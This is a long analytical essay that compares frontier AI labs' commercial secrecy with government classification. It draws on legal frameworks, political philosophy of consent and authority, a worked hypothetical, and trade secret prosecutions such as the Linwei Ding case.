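# Commercial secrecy at AI labs and state classification: which secures researchers' cooperation?

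## What trade secrecy, classification and buy-in mean

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models and keep much of their knowledge about building them secret. Their researchers sign confidentiality agreements when they take the job. Governments have a separate system, called classification, in which officials decide what information is secret, approve the people who may see it and punish disclosure. Many people believe that researchers who sign a company's agreement without complaint would refuse to work under classification. Testing that belief requires distinguishing between several kinds of secret information and several motives for accepting secrecy.

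### What a frontier lab keeps secret

In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the policy analyst Helen Toner (2026) said that Chinese companies could use intrusions and insiders to obtain American companies' intellectual property related to models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and hardware. Companies also guard their plans, such as what they will train next and when they will release it.

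The two items on the list that matter most here are model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They can be copied as a file, which anyone with enough hardware can use to run the model at once. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that improves AI systems and that a person can carry in their head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes among these insights methods used during training (network design, data cleaning), methods applied afterwards (such as using people's ratings of answers to steer the model) and methods that make a finished model run faster or answer better.

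A company can keep its weights on a small number of secured servers and monitor who accesses them, but insights are scattered across code, design documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of everyone who has worked with them. Some insights run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes them awkward to steal, while others are tiny. Specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the network design used in today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

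A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they amount to one model, which later models will overtake. A stolen technique is worth little to someone without chips, data and engineers, but someone who has them can use it to improve every model they train from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some insights give an advantage for weeks, others perhaps for years.

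Engineering can do much to protect weights, but protecting insights depends heavily on the people who hold them. The twenty specialists in the RAND study rated spying through human sources, and lapses by a company's own staff, as highly feasible for every grade of adversary. These are expert ratings, not counts of thefts, and insiders can take weights as well. One known case fits the pattern. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*.

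The standard remedy is compartmentalization, which means splitting information so that each person sees only the part needed for the job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for guarding insights. It hinders research, because researchers make progress partly by comparing notes. They say protection against the most capable states would also involve government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Working at a company that went this far might be hard to distinguish from working in a classified program, which complicates any comparison between corporate and state secrecy.

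### From open publication to default secrecy

For most of the 2010s the leading labs published their main results. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper, and researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published the core method for learning from human preferences.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but withheld the full weights for fear of misuse, an early and much-discussed departure from open publication. It released them that November, and the method was public throughout. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI still described the design and training data in some detail but kept the weights and sold access to the model. Its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, omitted the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The distinction matters because a researcher might gladly stay silent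 for one reason but resent doing so for the other.

By July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were treating unpublished techniques as an established class of company asset, and they identified 44 distinct ways an outsider might obtain them. They also thought most frontier developers might already be taking the more basic precautions they describe. But the Chinese company DeepSeek published technical reports on its V3 and R1 models, which competed with leading American models on several benchmarks. Secrecy about methods therefore looks more like a choice by particular companies than a requirement of the work.

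### The two legal systems

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The statutory definition, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), covers almost every kind of business and technical information, including plans, methods and code, "whether tangible or intangible". Even facts an employee has memorized may qualify under *23.16 Trade Secret*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. To win a case, the owner must prove misappropriation, meaning wrongful acquisition, disclosure or use. A rival may lawfully work out the same technique independently or take a product apart to learn how it works.

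Classification is a government's legal designation of information as secret, with access limited to people it has approved and penalties for disclosure. The American rules come mainly from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Under the order an official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or produced it or had it produced. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, among them scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause. A private lab's own discovery does not obviously meet the ownership test. (Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate statute, which treats it as "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whoever produced it.)

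To see classified information, a person must have a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information for their job. The government grants a clearance if it decides, after a background investigation, that the person is eligible for access.

The table compares the two systems as they bear on an individual researcher. The trade secret column follows the Code and the U.S. Congress's *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016). The classification column follows the executive order and ODNI's *Standard Form 312* (2013), the agreement that people with clearances sign. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.)

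| | Trade secret | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposes the duty | The company, by contract and security measures, with a statute behind it | The president, the vice president, an agency head or an official with written authority to classify |
| What triggers it | The information has value because others do not know it, and the owner guards it | The government owns, produced or controls the information, and disclosure could cause describable damage to national security |
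| Whom it binds | Staff who signed, and others who know or should know that the secret came to them through theft or a breach of duty | People who signed for access; the order's sanctions reach officials, contractors, licensees and grantees |
| How long it lasts | No fixed term; it ends when the information becomes generally known or the owner stops guarding it | Usually 10 years, or up to 25, with exceptions such as informants' identities and key weapons designs; a leak does not end it |
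| What a breach costs | Court orders and damages, plus up to twice the damages again if the breach was willful and malicious; prosecution for theft | Reprimand, suspension, dismissal or loss of access; prosecution |
| Whether a person can leave | Yes, and a court order under the federal act may not stop them from taking a new job; the duty to keep the secret goes with them | They can resign, but the duty continues for life unless the government releases them in writing |
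| Who reviews it | A court, if the owner sues within three years of discovering the breach | The agency, then an interagency appeals panel, then the president |

Commercial secrecy and state classification both start with a signed agreement and are both backed by criminal law, so it is too simple to say that companies use contracts and the state uses prison. The government issues a *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*, with the relevant laws and a set of questions and answers, for people about to sign.

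On paper, the state also accepts more limits on its reasons for secrecy than a company does. Under the Obama administration's order, officials may not classify information to hide violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. People with access who think a classification improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, and officials who knowingly classify too much can face sanctions. A company needs no reason beyond the value of the secret, and nobody reviews its decision unless a dispute reaches court. The main exception for employees in the U.S. Congress's act is immunity for reporting a suspected violation of law in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The state's safeguards may well be weaker in practice, since the appeals panel consists of executive-branch officials and the president can overrule it.

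Trade secrecy clearly restricts researchers less after they leave a job. They can join a competitor, and their duty of secrecy ends once the technique becomes common knowledge. Someone who held a clearance must stay silent about classified information until the government declassifies it, even if it has already appeared in a newspaper.

### Buy-in, compliance and legitimacy

Buy-in means researchers' willing cooperation with a secrecy rule. It differs from compliance, which an employer can secure with pay or the threat of a lawsuit. The two are hard to tell apart while those incentives remain. One researcher may say nothing about a training method because she would lose company shares that she does not yet fully own, and another because he thinks the method dangerous in the wrong hands. The difference appears only once she owns the shares and the company is unlikely to sue. Most people probably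 act from a mixture of motives, so the practical issue is how much of the silence would last without the incentives.

Researchers' cooperation matters more for protecting insights than for protecting model weights, because a company can log every access to a file but cannot listen to every conversation. Cooperative employees also do things no contract spells out, such as steering a friend at another lab away from a sensitive subject.

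Legitimacy has two senses that writers on secrecy often confuse. Normative legitimacy is a rule-maker's right to impose a rule. Descriptive legitimacy, a concept that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, is the belief among those bound by the rule that the rule-maker has that right. Either can exist without the other. Employees might sincerely accept a confidentiality rule that hides a serious hazard from the public, and the rule would then have descriptive legitimacy but a weak claim to normative legitimacy. A government might have every right to restrict a weapons design and still meet widespread resentment. Surveys and behavior provide evidence of descriptive legitimacy, but only argument can settle whether a rule is normatively legitimate, though that argument draws on facts about consent and harm.

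Buy-in does not prove descriptive legitimacy either. A researcher may keep a technique secret only because she fears its misuse, while believing her employer has no right to give orders about it.

Nobody can observe researchers' willingness directly, so the evidence has to come from what they do. Four useful signs are joining an organization with a secrecy rule, staying there, keeping the secret after leaving, and not protesting.

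Joining is probably the weakest of these signs of buy-in. Frontier labs offer high pay and computing power that few other employers can match, so signing a contract may reveal little about whether a researcher accepts its confidentiality clause. Staying away from classified work is just as ambiguous, because the United States generally grants clearances only to citizens, and many AI researchers never had the option. Staying in a job is stronger evidence, particularly when a person has good offers elsewhere and already owns their shares.

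Keeping a secret after leaving is the most informative sign of a researcher's buy-in, because the former employer then has the least control over them. It is also the hardest sign to observe, because a researcher may pass a technique on to new colleagues without leaving a trace, and a new employer that uses the same technique may have found it independently.

Protest is easier to see, but it is easy to mistake what it is about. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 as one over mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. By then the company had already placed its model Claude in classified environments. This example involves a company rather than individual researchers, but it shows that an objection to what the state does with AI need not be an objection to state secrecy.

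### Two rival claims

American labs still rely mainly on trade secrecy. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to leading models 30 days before anyone else outside the company, as Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports. Agencies will use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models qualify, but they may not use the order to require clearance before release. The Cairo Review's essay calls this state access without formal state control, and it lists security classification among the tools policymakers might use if labs refused to cooperate. Whether policymakers would gain anything from classification depends on which of two claims about corporate secrecy is closer to the truth.

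One claim is that corporate secrecy is a more legitimate substitute for state secrecy. On this view, researchers cooperate with a company where they would resist an official because they choose their employer, can leave, and often agree with the reasons for silence. Supporting evidence would include former employees keeping secrets after the money and legal threat have faded, researchers turning down classified work when the pay, project and their eligibility are comparable, and objections aimed specifically at government control of information. Good arguments that a freely signed contract creates a stronger obligation than a government designation would support the claim that corporate secrecy is more legitimate.

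The rival claim is that corporate secrecy is a fragile substitute for classification, because companies pay researchers to stay silent but job mobility and commercial pressure weaken that silence over time. This claim would gain support if techniques spread as people changed jobs, if disclosures rose once shares had vested, or if companies revealed their own secrets whenever a product launch or recruiting drive made it worthwhile. It would also gain support if classified programs had kept comparable secrets for much longer, provided that those secrets were as easy to carry away as an algorithmic insight.

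Both claims could be true. Researchers might regard a company's secrecy rule as fair because it leaves them free to change employers, and those who leave could take the company's techniques with them. Both claims also assume that researchers prefer corporate to state secrecy. If those who avoid classified work are put off by citizenship rules, lower pay or opposition to weapons, a government could remove some of those obstacles without changing how it classifies research.

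## Philosophical arguments: consent by contract and command by the state

People who think corporate secrecy has more normative legitimacy than state secrecy usually appeal to consent. A researcher agrees to a company's confidentiality rules when she takes the job, whereas officials can classify information without asking her.

### The argument from the signature

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

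1. People are free to share what they know unless they have a duty to keep quiet.
2. They can take on such a duty by agreeing to it, if the conditions for valid consent hold.
3. Those conditions hold when a researcher signs a lab's confidentiality agreement.
4. They do not hold when a government classifies what she knows.
5. Nothing except her consent could give anyone a right to her silence.

If all five claims are true, the company has a right to the researcher's silence and the government does not. A critic could dispute the claims about how researchers come to be bound, or deny that only consent can create a duty to stay silent.

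John Locke gave the classic statement of the underlying principle in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), arguing that people are naturally free and that nobody can subject them to political power without their consent. Few people formally agree to obey a government, so Locke added that anyone who uses its territory, even by travelling on its roads, consents tacitly. David Hume objected in 1748 that this is like saying a man who wakes up on a ship at sea consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when his only alternative is to jump overboard and drown.

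The philosopher A. John Simmons kept Locke's standard and concluded that existing states mostly fail it. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he argued that silence counts as consent only if people know it will, have a reasonable time and an easy way to object, and would not suffer severely for objecting. Most citizens never face such a choice, but a researcher who signs an employment contract does, so consent theory seems to favor the company. It would equally favor a government whose researchers signed an agreement on similar terms.

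Sissela Bok's *Secrets* (1982) addresses the prior question of whether secrecy needs justification at all. Bok holds that every lie needs justification but not every secret does, in a passage that Lee reproduces in *Bok*. Lee also quotes her defending some control over secrecy because people need it to protect their identity, plans, actions and property. A company has plans and property to protect too, but Bok doubted that ideas of privacy or personal autonomy could easily be extended from a lone entrepreneur to a large corporation.

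Bok also treated trade secrecy and military secrecy separately, and Kirkus Reviews noted that she tended to mistrust secrecy in the public sphere. Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into that division, because a training method can be both a company's property and something a foreign military would want. A defense of ordinary trade secrets may not be enough to cover it.

### What valid consent requires

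Writers on consent disagree about its exact conditions, but five cover most of what matters for a secrecy agreement: information, voluntariness, acceptable alternatives, limited scope and the ability to withdraw.

To consent to an agreement, a person needs to know what she is agreeing to, but nobody can show a researcher the secrets before she signs a secrecy agreement. She agrees to keep quiet about a kind of information, such as unpublished training methods, without knowing the particular facts. That is probably enough for ordinary technical knowledge. It is much less clear that she has agreed to conceal a serious danger she learns about only after joining, since she might never have signed had she known.

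Consent is not voluntary if it is obtained by threats or deception. High pay is not a threat, because a researcher who turns down a generous offer is no worse off than before. An employer comes closer to a threat when it tells departing employees to sign a new agreement or lose shares they have already earned, which is why OpenAI's exit agreements drew criticism in 2024.

A person can be free from threats and still have no acceptable alternative, as when only one employer within reach is hiring. AI researchers usually have several, including universities, companies that publish more, and other industries. Those who want to build the most capable models can choose only among the frontier labs, which all expect confidentiality. Missing out on frontier research is a real loss to an ambitious scientist, though much less severe than Hume's choice between the ship and the sea. A researcher whose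 visa depends on her employer is in a worse position.

The scope of a confidentiality agreement matters because agreeing to protect a training method is different from agreeing never to criticize the company or report a crime. An agreement that covers "all confidential information" leaves it unclear which of these a researcher has agreed to.

People who sign confidentiality agreements can usually leave the job, but their duty of secrecy continues. This does not make the agreements invalid, since a promise of secrecy that lapsed on resignation would be worth very little, and most people who sign understand this. But the longer the duty lasts, the more it matters that it covers only particular secrets and leaves people free to use their general skills elsewhere.

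All five conditions can be met to different degrees, but meeting one well cannot make up for failing another completely. For example, someone who signs a document at gunpoint has not consented, even if she read it carefully.

### Employers also command

Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) contains the best-known case against treating an employment contract as an agreement between equals. The contract fixes the pay but lets the employer decide most of the employee's duties later. Anderson calls this a form of government, and a "private" one because those in charge treat its decisions as none of the workers' business. She rejects the reply that workers are free to quit, since the same reasoning would imply that Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate.

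Her argument applies quite directly to secrecy. A researcher signs once, and from then on managers decide which results are confidential, who may discuss them and whether a paper can appear. A researcher who joined expecting to publish may find two years later that she cannot. In a classified program, too, the researcher makes a general promise and officials make the particular decisions under it.

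Frontier researchers have far more bargaining power than the poultry workers Anderson cites, whose employer refused them bathroom breaks. But she lists four ways of protecting people from those who govern them: exit, the rule of law, guaranteed rights and a voice in decisions. Exit protects lab researchers well, while the other three can protect them rather poorly. People with clearances are less free to leave their duties behind, but they have published rules and a formal procedure for contesting a classification. Anderson's objection therefore weakens the company's claim without showing that the state has a better one.

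### The case for the state

Defenders of state secrecy can deny that consent is necessary, most simply by appealing to public purpose. If disclosing a technique would help someone build a weapon, a researcher has a strong reason to keep quiet whether or not she has promised anything, and the state tells her through a classification order when that reason applies. Even Immanuel Kant and Jeremy Bentham, who argued for openness in government, accepted exceptions for national security, as Colaresi notes in *Not So Exceptional* (2014).

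Joseph Raz developed a more exact account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his view, an authority is legitimate over a person, whether or not she has consented to it, if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by relying on her own judgment. A patient who wants to recover, for example, does better by taking the dose her doctor prescribes than by working one out herself. The directive then replaces her own weighing of the reasons rather than adding another reason to weigh.

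The reasoning might apply to secrecy as follows. A researcher already has reason not to help a hostile state build dangerous systems. She does not know which of her techniques that state lacks, but intelligence officials may. She will make fewer harmful disclosures if she follows their decisions than if she decides for herself, so their decisions bind her.

On Raz's account, the state has authority over people only as far as its officials' judgment is better than theirs, so its authority can differ from person to person. His example is an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. An AI researcher probably understands what a technique does far better than an official, but the official knows more about foreign programs. The case for obeying the state is therefore stronger when a decision depends on intelligence about those programs than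 when it depends on the technique itself. A company's security team could also have authority on these terms if it judged the dangers well.

Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, bases the state's claim on democracy instead. She starts from the premise that democratic decisions bind people because of the procedure that produced them, whatever their content. A citizen who voted against a tax still has to pay it. Citizens therefore authorize a set of rules and powers and need not approve each policy made under them. Mokrosinska argues that if citizens can authorize a policy without assessing its content, they can also do so without knowing its content, even when the government conceals it.

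Mokrosinska discusses an objection from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who holds that citizens cannot endorse or oppose state actions they do not know about. The political theorist Dennis Thompson accepts secret policies if the government says publicly that it is keeping secrets in a given area and explains its reasons and procedures. Mokrosinska thinks a policy can have authority without this publicity, but grants that it helps citizens hold officials to account.

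The weak point in her argument is her proviso that democratic decisions bind only within limits, such as respect for citizens' equality. Citizens cannot tell whether a policy respects those limits if they cannot see it, so somebody else has to check for them. The case for the state therefore depends heavily on review by courts and legislatures, and on whether they have the knowledge and independence to overrule officials. Judges often defer to the executive on national security, and few legislators could assess a training method. Still, even weak review is more than a company's secrecy decisions normally get.

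Mokrosinska also argues that a government cannot bind someone by a directive it never tells her about, because an order can guide people only if they know about it. Classification can meet this requirement, since officials can tell a researcher what she must not disclose while telling the public nothing.

Whether people will cooperate is an empirical question, and the usual starting point is the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported obeying the law more, even after he controlled for how likely they thought punishment was. Their view of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on being treated fairly than on getting the result they wanted.

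The finding rests on people's own reports about everyday offenses such as speeding and littering, so it may not carry over to scientists with valuable secrets. If it does, researchers' cooperation depends less on whether a company or a government makes the rules than on whether researchers get a hearing and an honest explanation. A government that consulted researchers before classifying their work might win more cooperation than a lab that announced a publication ban by memo.

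### Cleared staff sign too

The contrast between contract and command is also incomplete because people with clearances sign a nondisclosure agreement, the SF-312. Nearly five million people held clearances when the government revised the agreement in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*.

The U.S. Government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* is structured as a contract, in which the signer accepts obligations in return for access to classified information. She promises to check with an official if she is unsure whether something is classified, and she signs over to the government any money she might make from an unauthorized disclosure. The agreement preserves existing rights to report wrongdoing to Congress and to inspectors general.

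Several features of Standard Form 312 match the conditions for valid consent. According to the *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*, which predates the form's 2013 version, a person who wants time to think before signing should get a reasonable amount. Signers are liable only if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the information was classified and that their action could disclose it. They can also ask the government to review particular information for declassification.

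Other features count against it. Nobody may change the wording, and anyone who refuses to sign loses the clearance and may lose the job. Most employees of large companies also sign standard terms, but a sought-after researcher could at least try to negotiate with a lab.

The leading case on such agreements is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and signed a promise not to publish anything about the agency without its prior approval. This was the CIA's own agreement; the SF-312 contains no such requirement. Snepp signed a similar agreement when he left in 1976, then published *Decent Interval*, a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam, without submitting it for review. For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information.

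The Court ruled against Snepp by six votes to three. It upheld an order that he submit future writings to the agency, and it imposed a constructive trust, which treated his profits from the book as the government's. He had already received about $60,000 in advances. The majority stressed that he had signed voluntarily, did not claim duress and had reaffirmed the obligation on leaving. The trial court in *United States v. Snepp* had found that he read and fully understood the agreement, and that he had to sign it to start work. A frontier lab could say much the same of its researchers.

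But the majority added in a footnote that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on him even without a signed agreement. It also argued that a former agent relying on his own judgment may reveal something that the agency, with its wider knowledge, would have recognized as harmful. This argument does not rely on consent and is close to Raz's reason for deferring to an authority.

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting with two colleagues, compared Snepp's promise to a noncompete, a contract term that bars an employee from joining a competitor for a period after leaving. Courts enforce noncompetes only if the employer has a legitimate interest to protect, the public interest does not outweigh it, and the restriction is not longer or broader than necessary. Snepp's duty to submit his writings had no fixed limit on time or scope, which would make most private noncompetes unenforceable.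 The majority replied that law meant to preserve business competition was irrelevant to a contract made to protect intelligence.

The disagreement shows that an agreement signed with the government may bind more tightly than one signed with a company, even when both signers understood what they were signing. Stevens also accepted that employees have a duty to protect their employers' confidential information even without a written contract, so a company's claim to a researcher's silence does not rest wholly on a signature either.

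### A duty laid on finished work

Cleared staff sign secrecy agreements, so the sharp difference is between a duty that a researcher accepts before learning a secret and one that others impose on work she has already done. Suppose a researcher at a private company, who has never held a clearance, develops a valuable technique and officials then classify it. Whether American law allows this is a separate question; the moral difficulty is that she made no promise to the government and received nothing from it. Someone who signs the SF-312 gets access to new information, but this researcher already knows everything the order covers.

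The researcher cannot avoid the duty by declining a job or resigning, and she cannot forget the technique. Simmons's conditions are almost entirely unmet. Locke's tacit consent does not justify the duty, because it would bind her to nearly any order a government might issue. If the order is legitimate, its legitimacy must come from democratic authority or the officials' better judgment of the danger.

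Companies sometimes do something similar, as when managers stop a team from publishing a result it had expected to share. If the original contract covers the case, the researcher has at least agreed in advance to let them decide. If it does not, the company needs a new agreement, which she can refuse.

A government could narrow the difference by saying in advance what kinds of research it would classify. People would then enter the field knowing the risk, although knowing about a rule is not the same as accepting it. The government could also offer researchers a contract, with payment and access to useful intelligence, before it restricted their work. A researcher who accepted would be in much the same position as any other cleared employee.

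### A worked example

A hypothetical researcher named Dana has job offers from two frontier labs and a university. She joins one of the labs and signs its confidentiality agreement. Two years later she works out a training method that greatly reduces the computing power a model needs, and officials classify it. In this example, the order is lawful and Dana has never held a clearance. Scores in the table range from 0 (condition not met) to 2 (condition met).

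| Condition | Lab's confidentiality agreement | Classification order |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 1: she knows what kinds of information it covers, but not the secrets themselves | 1: she knows the method, but officials may withhold their reasons |
| Voluntariness | 2: nobody threatened or deceived her | 0: the order binds her whether or not she agrees |
| Acceptable alternatives | 2: she had two other offers | 0: no choice of employer would free her from it |
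| Limited scope | 1: the company decides what counts as confidential | 1: it names one method, but may also reach later work that builds on it |
| A way out | 1: she can resign, and the duty ends once the secret becomes generally known | 0: resigning changes nothing, and only the government can end the duty |
| Total | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The scores are judgments, and the totals are only a rough guide. A zero for voluntariness means that the order does not rest on Dana's consent, whatever the other scores are. The order could still be legitimate, since Raz and Mokrosinska would both base its authority on something other than consent.

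The scores depend on Dana's circumstances. Suppose she had instead left the lab for a classified program and signed the SF-312 before learning anything secret. That agreement would score about six, because she could have stayed at the lab, although her duty would continue even if the secret leaked. If the lab's offer had been her only one and her visa had depended on it, the lab's agreement might drop to four or five. Most of the gap in the table comes from when the duty begins and whether Dana could have refused it, and little comes from whether a company or a government imposes it.

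### People who never signed

Even a perfect agreement between Dana and her employer would settle only what they owe each other. If two engineers promise to say nothing about a crack in a bridge, the drivers who cross it have not agreed to stay ignorant. Likewise, when a lab conceals a dangerous flaw in a model, the public bears part of the risk, and a researcher cannot consent on its behalf.

Mokrosinska distinguishes privacy from secrecy. Private information, in her sense, is nobody else's business. She grants that some groups may have a right to privacy, but denies that governments do, because they have to answer to citizens. A company could reasonably claim privacy for a customer list, but it would be much harder to justify that claim for a system's capacity to cause widespread harm. A lab with that kind of secret affects the public much as a government does, but does not have to answer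 to citizens.

Legal scholars have made related complaints about trade secret law in general. Kapczynski argues that the law once dealt mainly with fair competition, but lawyers have recast it as a kind of property law, so companies can now claim almost any confidential information as a trade secret. She thinks this is bringing the law into conflict with democracy. Graves and Katyal describe a shift "from trade secrecy to trade seclusion", in which companies use the law to hide information from the public as well as competitors.

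The public's lack of consent is a strong objection to labs hiding hazards but a much weaker one to their hiding techniques. A lab that withholds an algorithmic insight may be protecting the public, if publishing it would help others build dangerous systems. The lab can usually disclose that a hazard exists without explaining the method behind it.

Supporters of corporate secrecy can reply that classification also hides risks from the public. People who live near a secret weapons plant have no more agreed to be kept ignorant than a lab's neighbors have. The Claremont Review of Books argues that governments founded on consent endanger their legitimacy when they withhold what citizens need to judge them. It cites the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who thought secrecy had more often protected the executive from accountability. Rahul Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007)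 follows Thompson in placing the conflict within democracy itself, since voters need openness to hold officials to account while their government may need secrecy to protect them.

The reply shows that neither system has the public's informed consent. The state does have one advantage, because elected representatives can sometimes see what it keeps secret. Members of Congress do not have to sign the SF-312, though the *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* makes clear that they too must have a need to know. Citizens can also vote out a government that abuses its secrecy, if they find out, whereas they can restrain a private lab only through legislation, lawsuits or their choices as customers. The state's advantage is considerable when oversight works, but officials can remove most of it by withholding the important facts from the overseers.

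### One project or several

Some proposals go beyond classifying particular techniques and would merge the leading labs into a single government-backed project, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Rose Hadshar and colleagues examine the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) They think it very unclear whether centralization would be good or bad, but they guess, with little confidence, that it would be harmful on balance because it would increase the risk of concentrated power.

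Centralization would also undermine the conditions for researchers' consent. Dana could choose between two labs and a university, and if her lab treated her badly, she could leave for the other. With a single project, anyone in the West who wanted to work on the most capable systems would have to accept its rules or leave the field. Signing its secrecy agreement would then be weaker evidence of consent than signing the same agreement today. Anderson's other protections, such as legal rights and a voice in decisions, would have to protect researchers as competition between employers does now.

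The public would also lose independent scrutiny. Researchers at rival labs can often tell when a company exaggerates the safety of its systems or plays down a danger, because they have built similar ones. If everyone with that knowledge worked for one secret project, few people outside it could challenge its leaders' claims or notice that they were misusing the technology.

Supporters of centralization would answer that every additional project adds people who might leak secrets or spy, and that an elected government would be more accountable than several companies working for their investors. The security argument is weaker than it looks, because a merged project might employ as many people as the separate labs did, and a government might be able to protect several labs to a high standard. The accountability argument depends on whether legislators and courts could supervise a project whose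 work they could barely see.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought recommend improving whichever arrangement comes about and do not favor pushing for a single project. They are interested in governance structures that avoid the worst dangers of either a single project or several. Their worry about power counts against merging the labs more than against classification itself. A government could classify a few techniques and leave several labs in competition. Researchers would then keep most of their choice of employer, though they would still have no choice about the classified work.

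## Court records: what trade secret law can and cannot enforce against AI researchers

To legally enforce an agreement that a researcher signed, a company has to persuade a judge or interest a prosecutor after she leaves. That is much easier if she has taken files than if she has taken only what she remembers. In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, the company can almost never stop her from joining a competitor.

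### The civil claim

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court, and state laws provide much the same protection. The owner has to prove that each of three elements is more likely true than not.

The information must meet the legal definition of a trade secret. The owner has to identify the secret specifically, and "our training methods" is too vague. A lab can no longer claim a technique it has described in a paper, and it may struggle to claim research notes that every employee and contractor can browse.

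The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. A lab that sells access to its models over the internet meets this requirement easily.

Most disputes are about whether someone misappropriated a secret. A person does so by acquiring a secret that they know, or have reason to know, was obtained by improper means, which include theft, bribery, deception, breaking a duty of secrecy and persuading someone else to break one. Disclosing or using a secret without the owner's consent is also misappropriation if the person got it improperly, had a duty to keep it secret, or knew or should have known that it came from someone who had obtained it improperly or had such a duty. An owner suing a rival lab therefore has to show what people at that lab knew.

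Companies usually sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement as well. A contract can cover information that doesn't qualify as a trade secret, but it binds only the person who signed it. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against its former engineer Xuechen Li alleged breach of contract, trade secret misappropriation, fraud, and violation of California's computer access law.

### Two federal crimes

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made some trade secret theft a federal crime. Section 1832 of Title 18 of the United States Code covers theft for commercial gain, and section 1831 covers theft that benefits a foreign government. Both apply to people who copy, pass on or knowingly receive stolen secrets, and to attempts and conspiracies. Section 1831 covers helping a foreign company only if a foreign government owns, controls or sponsors it. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing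 AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) sets out the maximum penalties for individuals, which apply to each count separately.

| | Civil claim | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The owner | Federal prosecutors | Federal prosecutors |
| State of mind | Knew, or had reason to know, of the improper means or the duty of secrecy | Intended to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer | Intended or knew that a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for it, would benefit |
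| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Maximum for an individual | Court orders and damages, up to triple for a willful and malicious breach | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
| Maximum for an organization | The same | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is more | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is more |

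The prosecution of Linwei Ding tested both sections. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, between about May 2022 and April 2023 he took more than two thousand pages of confidential material on the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train large AI models. Over the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

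On January 29, 2026, after an eleven-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On August 20 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage counts because the prosecution had not shown that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The evidence linking him to that government included his application to a state-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, but he applied in late 2023, months after the period the judge was considering.

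On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, less one day. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for the seriousness of the offense. He also gave Ding two years of supervised release, fined him $25,000 and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that the case had already ended his career and might lead to his removal from the United States. For someone with a researcher's earning power, losing that career may well be a heavier penalty than the sentence.

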